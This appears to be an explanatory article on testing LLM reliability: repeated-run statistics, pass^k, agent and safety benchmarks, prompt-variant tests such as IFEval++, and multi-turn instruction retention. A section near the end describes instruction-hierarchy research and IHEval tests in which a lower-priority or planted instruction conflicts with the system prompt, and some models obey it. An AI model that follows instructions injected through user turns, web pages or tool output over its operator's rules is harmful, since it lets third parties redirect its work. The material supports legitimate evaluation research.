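If a model fails with probability f on each run, it passes all of N independent runs with probability (1 − f)^N. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough runs that a model with a 1% failure rate would be unlikely to pass them all. Such a model would pass 299 runs with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so 299 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

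| Runs, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten perfect sleep posts in a row are therefore weak evidence. A model that fails one run in four would still produce ten in a row about 6% of the time. For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the figure in the table.

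Supporting the same 1% claim takes 473 runs if the tester allows for one failure. The tester should choose the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, because someone who sees a failure at run 250 and keeps going until the numbers look acceptable will make the claim too often.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. Broadwater warns that changes in the provider's service can affect several runs at once, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If a server malfunctions for an hour and the tester does all 299 runs in that hour, the same fault could affect all of them. Spreading the runs over several days helps. The tester should also check that the provider isn't returning a saved response. The conference paper on Broadwater's study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports a check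 of this kind, which confirmed that every combination of prompt and temperature had 100 separate samples.

Running the sleep post prompt 299 times supports a claim about that prompt only. Running 299 different prompts drawn at random from real requests, once each, would support a claim about the average failure rate on such requests, but wouldn't show whether any particular request was safe to repeat.

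### Error bars when prompts have many runs

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each, and a model passes 900 of the 1,000 runs. The tester learns much less about other prompts from ten runs of the same prompt than from one run each of ten different prompts. So treating the 1,000 results as independent, which gives a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on other prompts.

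Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If there are M prompts with N runs each, the variance of the average pass rate is:

Var = (τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across prompts, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the variation between runs of the same prompt. For model A, τ² is 0 and w is 0.09, so the standard error really is 0.95 points. For model B, τ² is 0.09 and w is 0, so the standard error is 3 points.

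Extra runs reduce only the w/N part. Even if the tester ran each of the 100 prompts a thousand times, model B's standard error would still be 3 points, because the uncertainty comes from prompts that aren't in the test. If the tester could collect only 1,000 responses, running 1,000 different prompts once each would give the most precise average. But the tester couldn't estimate pass^k from single runs, so a reliability test has to give up some precision in the average to measure consistency.

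The tester can treat each prompt as a cluster by calculating one pass rate per prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error. The differences between the observed rates already include the noise between runs, so there is no need to add it again. The same method works for pass^k, with one estimate per prompt. Another option is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws prompts at random from the test, keeps all the runs for each one, and records how much the result changes. Variants of one prompt, such as three versions of the sleep post, should stay together as a single cluster.

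These error bars apply when the tester wants to know about a wider range of requests. If the tester only wants to know how the model does on these 100 prompts, more runs can make the answer as precise as they like. Milletarì and Kundu caution that neither more runs nor a better formula can correct for prompts that don't represent what users ask.

### Thinkingbox

Li and colleagues built Thinkingbox to measure how reliably agents complete business tasks. Its 507 tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical task, an employee asks for access to an application, and the agent has to check the employee's role, existing access, and required approvals before changing anything. The agent also receives a company policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, so following instructions is a large part of the work.

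GPT-5.4-mini plays the user, answering the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the task. For 30 tasks, a judge also checks the final message. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task, which comes to 10,140 runs per model. The six with the highest pass@1, which is simply the average pass rate, were:

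| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 67 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 58 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |

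GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one point apart on pass@1, but otherwise Astra resembles model B and Kimi-K3 resembles model A. Astra either always passed or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of all the models and completed nearly every task at least once, but it seldom passed a task all 20 times. Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

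The top two models show why both measures should have error bars. The 95% intervals for pass@1 overlap almost entirely, at 62.8 to 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.2 to 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The intervals for pass^20 are far apart, at 43.2 to 51.8% for Opus 5 and 26.7 to 34.5% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues calculated the pass^20 figures inconsistently. Opus 5's figure equals the share of tasks it passed every time, 241 out of 507, so it appears to be the stricter estimate, while the others are plug-in estimates. Using the same method for both models would widen the gap.

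Some of the variation came from the simulated user, whose wording changed from run to run. In an audit of 19,390 of these replies, two language models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory statements, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The results therefore measure how well an agent handles slightly different conversations about the same task. This is closer to real use than an exact repeat, but it makes failures harder to attribute to the agent.

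Consistency also depends on the task. Astra's pass^20 on Thinkingbox was about 80% of its pass@1. On *FinancialAuditBench*, its pass^8 was 13%, about 30% of its single-run pass rate of 44%.

### What a few runs miss

Most safety benchmarks run each prompt once or a few times. To find out what this misses, Broadwater chose about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and ran four models on them at temperature zero. With three runs per prompt, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is best, and most models had no failures on a large majority of prompts. With 100 runs, all four models had a smaller share of prompts with no failures. Some of that drop was inevitable because a model has more chances to fail in 100 runs than in three.

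The conference paper concludes that testing with few runs substantially underestimates the risk. The evidence from a larger study is more mixed. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate test:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
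| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, because errors in the estimates for individual prompts cancel out over thousands of prompts. But five runs missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail, and more than two-thirds of those for Gemma. The formula for N runs predicts this, since a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 95% chance of showing no failures in five runs and a 22% chance in 150.

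An operator can therefore estimate the number of failures per month from a few runs of many prompts, but finding out which requests can fail takes many more runs of each. Broadwater found that estimates levelled off after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but that is too few to find rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will more likely than not pass 50 runs in a row.

Errors by the judge could have caused some of the apparent failures. The judge's grades matched a person's on 80% of 200 responses. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one safe response in a thousand would, over 150 runs, record at least one failure on about 14% of the prompts that a model always answered safely. Gemma failed on only 5% of prompts in 150 runs, so the rate of random false alarms on its responses must have been below one in a thousand, but the rate could have been higher for Qwen's.

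Repeating a prompt makes the measured failure rate more precise, but the rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the study with 100 runs, Gemma's failure rate was 4.25 times that of GPT-OSS 20B when only harmful responses counted. Including responses that failed to refuse a harmful request raised the ratio to 11.4, and including gibberish lowered it to 2.5.

### Where to spend extra runs

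Running every prompt 150 times took 854,100 responses per model in the larger study, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts were worth the extra runs. They used the five-run results to train a program that predicts failures from a prompt's wording and meaning. They then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed by predicted risk and checked the ranking against the 150-run results.

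The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection of the same size. For Qwen, running the top 493 prompts 150 times each found 201 more prompts that could fail. Together with the first five runs of every prompt, this takes about 102,000 responses, or 12% of the number needed to run every prompt 150 times.

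A much simpler rule did almost as well as the trained program. It ranked each prompt by its similarity in meaning to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. For Qwen, the top 10% by this rule contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random selection, compared with 2.54 times for the trained program. For Gemma, the figures were 1.68 and 1.87. Choosing the longest prompts helped with Gemma but was worse than chance with Qwen.

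The approach still leaves at least about three-quarters of the hidden failures outside the top 10%, so a low predicted risk doesn't mean a prompt is safe. The evidence comes mainly from two small models and one safety benchmark. A second test, with 313 prompts, had results in the same direction but very few hidden failures.

Something similar may work for instruction following, though these studies did not test it. If a model misses the word count in one of five sleep posts, it would be sensible to give extra runs to other prompts with a minimum length, even if they have passed so far. The tester should also give extra runs to some randomly chosen prompts to find failures the ranking missed. The high-risk prompts will probably fail more often than average, so their failure rate can't represent the whole test.

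## Rewording the prompt and changing small details

A model that writes at least 400 words on every run of one sleep prompt may still fall short when another user phrases the request differently. A cousin prompt may differ from the original in wording, in a detail or in an added harmless requirement. Dong and colleagues illustrate three such changes with IFEval's sleep prompt:

| Version | What the user requests | What the checker tests |
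|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post on sleeping well "with at least 400 words" | At least 400 words |
| Reworded | A "blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 words |
| Extra requirement | The original post, in plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed detail | The original post, but "with around 450 words" | Around 450 words |

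The checker doesn't test the extra requirement, so a post with no blank lines would still pass. The added instruction is there to test whether it makes the model miss the original one.

To score a group of k cousin prompts, the tester runs each prompt once:

reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise

A model's score is the share of groups in which every response passes. When k is 1, each group contains only the original prompt, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

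### Changing only the word count

Dong and colleagues began with a pilot experiment on 48 IFEval prompts that could take a word limit. They had GPT-5-mini turn each prompt into a template, then filled in every combination of "at least", "at most" or "around" and a number from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. This produced 10,944 prompts, which they ran on Qwen3 8B.

The results were unstable. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, even though any response that met the first limit would also meet the second. The model did worst with "around". A larger model, Qwen3 32B, was unstable in the same way.

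Some of this instability would appear even if the number had no effect. Each combination of relation and number had only 48 prompts, so if the true pass rate were 80% throughout, two neighbouring numbers could easily differ by eight points by chance. The researchers normally ran models at temperature zero, but even then, a small change in the prompt can lead to a different first sentence and then to a different post, much as a new random draw would. The pilot shows that one result at 600 words is a poor guide to the result at 610, but it can't show whether the model handles 610 worse.

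### How Dong and colleagues built IFEval++

IFEval++ extends the same idea to all 541 IFEval prompts. For each prompt, a language model wrote three rewordings, three versions with an extra requirement and three with a changed detail. With the original, this makes ten prompts per group and 5,410 in total. If a constraint had a number or keyword, that was the detail changed, and the checker's settings were updated to match. Some constraints, such as a requirement to respond in JSON, have no such detail, so the language model changed the task and kept the constraint.

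GPT-5-mini then compared every new prompt with the checker's code, using the method that had caught nearly all the deliberate errors described earlier. The process repeated until each group had nine valid variants.

Faulty variants matter more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because a single faulty variant makes its whole group impossible to pass. If 1% of the generated variants were faulty and the faults fell at random, about 8.6% of groups would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues argue that GPT-5's score shows most of the prompts to be valid. Their argument is reasonable, but GPT-5 failed more than a fifth of the groups, and faulty variants could explain some of those failures.

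### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 commercial and 26 open models. They used strict scoring and turned reasoning on for models that supported it. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in July 2026, but its newest models date from September 2025. The table includes the best commercial model, the best open model, and the two models with the largest relative drops. The three middle columns give reliable@4, which covers the original prompt and three variants of one kind.

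| Model | Original prompts | With rewordings | With extra requirements | With changed details | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The models lost between 18.3% (GPT-5) and 61.8% (Qwen3 0.6B) of their original scores. Most did best on rewordings. This makes sense because a reworded prompt calls for the same response, while an extra requirement or a new number changes what the model has to write.

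The order of the models also changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts, with 84.3%, but seventh on reliable@10, with 61.6%. Another model scored 88.4% on the original prompts but fell just behind Gemma on reliable@10, with 61.2%. The exact ranks on reliable@10 mean little, since only 2.2 points separated second place from eighth, and a score near 62% on 541 groups has a margin of error of about four points. But the results do show that two models can differ on the original prompts and be about equal when they have to pass every variant.

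A company's newer models generally did better than its older ones. LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 57.1% on reliable@10, and its successor, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored 71.0%. Larger models usually did better too, although Qwen3 14B beat Qwen3 32B on reliable@10 despite scoring lower on the original prompts.

Dong and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of four models and found that more reasoning usually helped, most clearly in GPT-5-mini. They read the models' reasoning and found that it could help a model work out what the user wanted and adapt its answer. For Qwen3 32B, however, more reasoning lowered the score. LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, came first among the open models.

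The researchers also tried different system prompts. Giving the model a persona reduced reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and each persona's effect depended on the model. A system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions carefully did not help. An operator who uses a system prompt should therefore include it in the test.

### Differences between constraints

Dong and colleagues broke down the results for six of the stronger models by type of constraint. Three of these types appear in the sleep post. The figures below are averages over the six models.

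| Constraint | Average pass rate | All ten prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Title in double angular brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| No commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| JSON | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| All capital letters | 79.7% | 38.7% |

The paper labels the middle column "standard accuracy", but it seems to cover all ten prompts in each group, not just the original. JSON has 17 groups, and several of the models' JSON rates, such as 93.5%, could come from 170 responses but not from 17. If so, the models met the JSON constraint on more than 90% of prompts but still failed at least once in over 40% of the groups.

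Models differed widely on word counts. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 88.0% of those groups, and Qwen3 32B in 40.0%. Dong and colleagues suggest that counting is hard because a model processes text as tokens, which don't correspond exactly to words. They offer a similar explanation for capital letters, where a model may not recognise which tokens contain lower-case letters. They did not test either idea.

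All six models, from three American and two Chinese companies, failed between six and eight of the 17 JSON groups. The models may share a weakness, but a few faulty variants would produce the same pattern. Anyone using IFEval++ to choose a model for JSON output should read the failed responses first.

### How much of the drop comes from the wording

A model has more chances to fail on ten prompts than on one, so GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4% is not enough to show that rewording confuses it. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in 65.8% of groups, considerably less than it did. The other models also did considerably better than this calculation predicts. It gives 43.9% for LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 71.0%, and 0.4% for Qwen3 0.6B, which scored 22.2%. The failures therefore cluster in certain groups, probably because some constraints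 are hard for a model however the user words them.

Single variants were not much harder than the originals for the best models. Dong and colleagues also report reliable@2, which needs only two passes. GPT-5 scored between 93.0% and 93.7% on this measure for all three kinds of change, so it must have passed at least 93% of the individual variants in those pairs. Most of its fall to 78.4% comes from having to pass all ten.

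A model may fail a variant because the variant is harder, not because the model is inconsistent. A model that normally writes 700 words about sleep will pass "at least 400 words" and fail "around 450 words", even though it treated both prompts the same way. The second constraint is stricter because it also sets an upper limit, and "around" was already the hardest of the three relations in the pilot. "Around" also leaves the acceptable range to the checker. If the checker allowed 10% either way, a 500-word post would fail, although many users would accept it. Comparing "at least 400" with "at least 430" would test the effect of the number alone, because the relation stays the same.

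Another complication is that each variant gets only one run. When one of ten responses fails, the wording may have caused it, or the model may fail one run in ten whatever the wording. In the appendix to their paper, Dong and colleagues compare the two measures by running each original prompt ten times at temperature 1:

| Model | Original prompts, one run | Same prompt, ten runs (pass^10) | Ten cousin prompts (reliable@10) |
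|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Every model did 12 to 18 points worse on ten cousin prompts than on ten repeats, so the changes to the prompts seem to matter. But repeating the same prompt alone produced a drop more than half as large as the total for the three Qwen models, and almost a third as large for LLaMA. This split between repetition and prompt changes is approximate because the repeats ran at temperature 1 and the cousin prompts at zero. Some of the changes in the cousin prompts also alter the difficulty, so the remaining gap is not due to wording alone.

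The tester can separate these effects by running each version several times. Suppose a model runs ten versions of the sleep prompt ten times each and fails ten of the 100 runs. If all ten failures are on "around 450 words", that version is the problem. If they are spread over the versions, the model probably fails about one run in ten regardless of the wording. With only one run per version, the tester might see nine passes and one failure in either case.

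Observed pass rates will differ somewhat between versions of a prompt by chance. If the true pass rate is 90% for every version and each is run ten times, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. A version that passes eight of its ten runs is therefore no evidence that the model is sensitive to the changes, but one that passes only two almost certainly is.

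Scores also depend on the number of variants, k. In a further experiment, which used only rewordings, scores kept falling as k rose to about 16. Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same with a few rewordings, but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher with more. A reliable@10 score is therefore not comparable with a reliable@4 score, or with another reliable@10 score based on different kinds of change.

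### Predicting and reducing the failures

An operator who knew in advance which prompts a model would fail could reword them or send them to another model. Dong and colleagues tried three ways of predicting failure in Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they used 600 prompts it had passed and 600 it had failed. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

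Asking the two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 scored 0.549 and 0.518, hardly better than guessing. Measuring how familiar the prompt's text was to each model scored about the same, at 0.497 and 0.529. The best method was a probe, a small statistical model that reads the language model's internal activity just before it starts to write. Probes trained on 400 other prompts scored 0.757 and 0.759.

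A probe at that level would rank about one pair in four incorrectly, and Dong and colleagues do not consider it reliable. Even 0.76 may be slightly too high, because they chose the best layer of each model using the same prompts they report results for. The probe may also have learned mainly which types of constraint are hard. For example, a prompt that requires capital letters is likely to fail, and anyone could predict that without access to the model's internal activity.

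When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, its reliable@10 declined slightly. Training it on new cousin prompts made from IFEval raised the score from about 35% to over 45%. They removed training prompts that exactly matched a test prompt, but near copies could have remained, so the gain may not carry over to requests unlike those in IFEval.

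Repeated sampling worked best. The model answers each prompt several times at temperature 1, and a selector picks a response that meets the constraints. A group passes if each of its ten prompts has at least one passing response. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3 4B and 8B both beat LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct's single-run score of 71.0%. Scores levelled off at around 12 samples.

This fits the results on repeated runs, since the Qwen models often fail a prompt on one run and pass it on the next. But the experiment assumed a selector that always recognises a passing response. A program can do this for a word count, but checking for a calming tone would require a judge that makes its own errors. An operator would also have to pay for both the judge and the extra responses.

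### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses repeats and variants together to test models from late 2026. It covers 18 models and 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, with the colours separated by semicolons.

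The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as a seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues report three main scores:

| Score | What it rewards | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A correct answer on a single run | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | At least one success in four attempts within a family | 100% |
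| Family pass^4 | Consistent success over repeated runs and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4. OpenAI launched it on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a week before the exam came out. The gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least consistent. Even the weaker models could usually answer a question from each family at some point, so they mainly lacked consistency.

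Family pass^4 must involve some averaging, over either runs or categories, because the top score of 92.4% would be 125.7 families out of 136, and a simple count of families without a mistake would be a whole number. If the score took one of four runs at random for each question in a family, a family with one wrong answer among its 16 would score 0.75 rather than 0. The share of families that a model answered perfectly could then be lower than its family pass^4.

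The best model got a single question wrong 2 to 4% of the time, so Faisal is also wrong to conclude from 92.4% that it "fails nearly 8% of the time". Ordinary variation between runs, rather than rewording, could account for most or all of the fall from about 97% to 85.8%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent failures, would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time.

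The choice of questions pushes the scores down. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. The five were the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but, as with AdvancedIF, the scores don't show how often models fail in general. Some seeds may not reflect a real weakness. If each model failed a question 2% of the time, there would be a 33% chance of at least one error in the 20 runs. New questions will have the same bias, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

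Only a small part of the exam concerns instruction following. The constraint satisfaction category has 52 text questions, grouped into 13 families, about obeying format rules and prohibitions that go against what the model would naturally write. Each family accounts for 7.7 points of the category score. Visual perception produced 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbols than on images. A high overall score therefore depends largely on how well a model reads pictures, and a tester who cares about word limits should look at the constraint satisfaction results separately.

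### Are models sensitive, or is the scoring too rigid?

Researchers were studying the effects of wording before IFEval++. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues measured how much models react to features of a prompt that should make no difference, such as its formatting. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing every task with several prompts, and Cao and colleagues measured how models perform on the worst wording of each request. When a response can only pass or fail, a model passes on the worst wording only if it passes on all of them, so reliable@k computed only on rewordings is close to Cao and colleagues' measure.

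*Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* argues, by contrast, that rigid scoring makes models seem more sensitive to wording than they are. Suppose a quiz program accepts only the letter B. A model replies "B" to one wording of a question and "the second option" to another. The program would record a change in accuracy even though both replies are correct. A person or a judge model would accept both.

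This objection is strong for tests of knowledge but weaker for constraints of form. A post of 380 words is too short for a user who wanted 400, whoever grades it. If another program needs the single letter B as input, answering "the second option" is a real failure. In the neon sign question, a model that lists the right colours with commas between them has read the sign correctly but broken the instruction, so whether it should pass depends on whether the tester wants to measure sign reading or instruction-following.

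Strict scoring could still exaggerate some of the drops on IFEval++. Dong and colleagues used it throughout, so a model can fail a whole group just because a friendlier wording prompts it to begin with a greeting. The undefined range for "around 450 words" is another possible cause. A tester who has saved the responses can easily check this by scoring them again with loose rules or a wider range. If the difference between wordings mostly disappears, the scoring caused it; otherwise, the model really does respond differently.

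Reliable@10 can also be too generous for a user who meant the extra requirements, because the checker ignores them. A model can pass every prompt in a group while disregarding a third of the changes.

### Choosing which variants to test

A reliability score depends on which prompt variants are tested, and the rewordings a language model produces may not match what users write. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) draws on traditional software engineering to argue that reliability should be assessed for specified users and conditions of use. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. Testing on a representative sample of use may find fewer unknown faults, but it gives better evidence of how reliable the service will be for its users.

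By that standard, Humanity's First Exam is mainly a test for finding faults, since its seeds come from known failures. IFEval++ did not select its prompts for failure, but it gives each kind of change equal weight, and real users may reword a request far more often than they change "at least" to "around". Its score drops show that models with high scores can fail on similar requests, but they don't measure how often an operator's users will see such failures.

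For the sleep post, the tester could start by measuring the effect of wording with five or six phrasings from real users, all with the same constraints and checker settings. A second set could change the minimum to 380 or 430 words, and a third could add a requirement, which would be scored separately. Ten runs of each version would be enough to reveal a phrasing that fails half the time, but not one that fails 1% of the time.

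The tester can then report the average pass rate for each set next to the share of groups in which everything passed. If the average is 97% for every phrasing but everything passes in only 75% of groups, users will see occasional failures however they phrase the request, and checking responses and retrying the failures should help. If one phrasing passes only 40% of the time, the operator has a specific fault to fix, perhaps by rewriting the request before it reaches the model.

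## Testing instructions that must hold through long conversations and agent work

A user who likes the sleep post might ask for a series and tell the model at the start to use no commas in any blog post until further notice, except inside quotations. The sleep post's five constraints applied to a single response. This standing instruction has a scope (blog posts, but not the model's other replies), a duration (until the user cancels it) and an exception (quotations). The model can break it in any post, so the tester has to judge each post and decide how to combine the verdicts.

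The checker also needs information about whether a reply is a blog post, whether the user has withdrawn the rule, and whether a comma is inside a quotation. A checker that only searches posts for commas would miss another mistake, leaving the commas out of an email.

### Which instruction takes priority

Developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt. Users then add their own, and an agent also reads files, web pages and tool output, which may contain instructions from anyone. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that when these conflict, a model should give priority to the system prompt, then the user's current message, then the earlier conversation, then tool output. Under this order, the model should keep following a company's rules even if a customer tries to cancel them, and an agent should ignore instructions in a web page it is only meant to read.

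Models have to learn this order, because a system prompt is ordinary text with a marker in front of it. In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave open models the same text as a system prompt and as a user message. Attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes, hardly differed between the two. They concluded that how well a model follows system prompts depends more on its training data than on the marker.

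*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on this order of priority, using 3,538 examples from nine tasks. It ran each task in three ways: with all instructions in one message, with instructions split between sources that agreed, and with a lower-priority instruction that conflicted with the main one. In one conflict, the system prompt tells the model to list the verbs in the user's text, but the user's message asks for a Spanish translation. Claude 3 Sonnet responded by listing the verbs in Spanish.

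| Model | One message | Sources agree | Sources conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

These models date from 2024, so the scores are outdated, but the test design is still useful. Llama 3.1 70B could clearly do the tasks, since it had the highest score in the table when all the instructions were in one message. Its score of 14.0 when instructions conflicted therefore comes mostly from following the wrong instruction.

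Models also followed the main instruction more often when it was worded strictly, and less often when the conflicting instruction was worded strictly, although strictness should not affect priority. Adding the order of priority to the system prompt did not noticeably help.

### Conversations of up to ten turns

SysBench has 500 system prompts, each followed by five user messages. Annotators selected the system prompts from real use, rewrote them, and prepared a checklist for each message. Just over a fifth of the messages conflict with the system prompt. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with people more than 94% of the time.

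Qin and colleagues report two measures for whole responses. The instruction satisfaction rate is the share of turns in which the response meets every relevant constraint. The session stability rate is the share of all turns that come before the first failure. GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the first measure and 54.4% on the second, the highest of the 16 models, though it also judged the responses.

When later messages depended on earlier ones, 84.8% of GPT-4o's conversations were free of mistakes after one turn, and 33.7% after five. This share would fall even at a constant failure rate, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model was forgetting. Of the conversations still free of mistakes, 78 to 82% remained so after each further turn, with no downward trend. Five turns were too few to show GPT-4o getting steadily worse.

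But one mistake can make the next more likely. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones, its later replies generally improved, mostly in conversations where messages depended on each other. Similarly, in IHEval, models given a formatting rule in the system prompt averaged 79.6 when an earlier exchange followed the rule, but as low as 59.5 when it conflicted with the rule. Good earlier replies may also be why Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns.

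*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests "instruction retention" in 69 of its 273 conversations. In each of the 69, the first message sets a rule for everything that follows. For example, a user organising a children's film festival asks the model never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, then later requests historical films without mentioning the rule. The tested model receives the conversation and writes only the final reply.

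The judge receives only that reply and one yes-or-no question about it, which a person wrote for that conversation. Its verdicts matched those of human graders about 94% of the time. When it received the whole conversation and general criteria instead, agreement fell to 37%. A tester with a long transcript should therefore probably give the judge narrow questions, each with only the text needed to answer it.

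In human grading at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 58.6% of the retention conversations and GPT-4o passed 14.3%. These scores make failure look more common than it ordinarily is, because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed. Performance did not visibly rise or fall with the number of turns.

Newer models do much better on the test as a whole. Meta's Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard in April 2026 with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.1 points. That score combines instruction retention with remembering facts about the user, editing earlier drafts and staying consistent. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that retention is one of the two categories in which models have improved most. They also changed the judge and revised 54 of the tasks, so the new scores are not directly comparable with those from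 2025.

### Longer conversations

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, in which a conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row. The simulated user adds, removes and changes constraints, switches topics, and sometimes returns to an earlier topic. Each topic has its own constraints, so the model has to work out which ones apply. Programs check nine groups of constraints and a judge checks three.

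Across 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted an average of 19.3 turns and met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Its longest run without a mistake averaged 8.8 turns. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the ten models, lasted an average of 7.9 turns and met every constraint in 3.9.

GPT-5 therefore failed about 27% of its turns. If a model fails each turn independently with probability f, the average number of turns before three failures in a row is:

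(1 − f³) / (f³ × (1 − f))

At a failure rate of 27%, this gives about 68 turns, far more than the 19 that GPT-5 lasted. Its failures must have clustered, perhaps because a constraint it handled badly stayed in force, or because the conversations became harder as constraints built up. A model that has just broken an instruction is therefore more likely than usual to break one in its next reply.

Jia and colleagues also measure recovery, the share of failures that are followed by a success. GPT-5 scored 29.1%, but this figure is pushed down because every conversation ends with three failures in a row, and the first two always count as failed recoveries. A model that made two separate mistakes earlier and recovered immediately from both would score only 50%.

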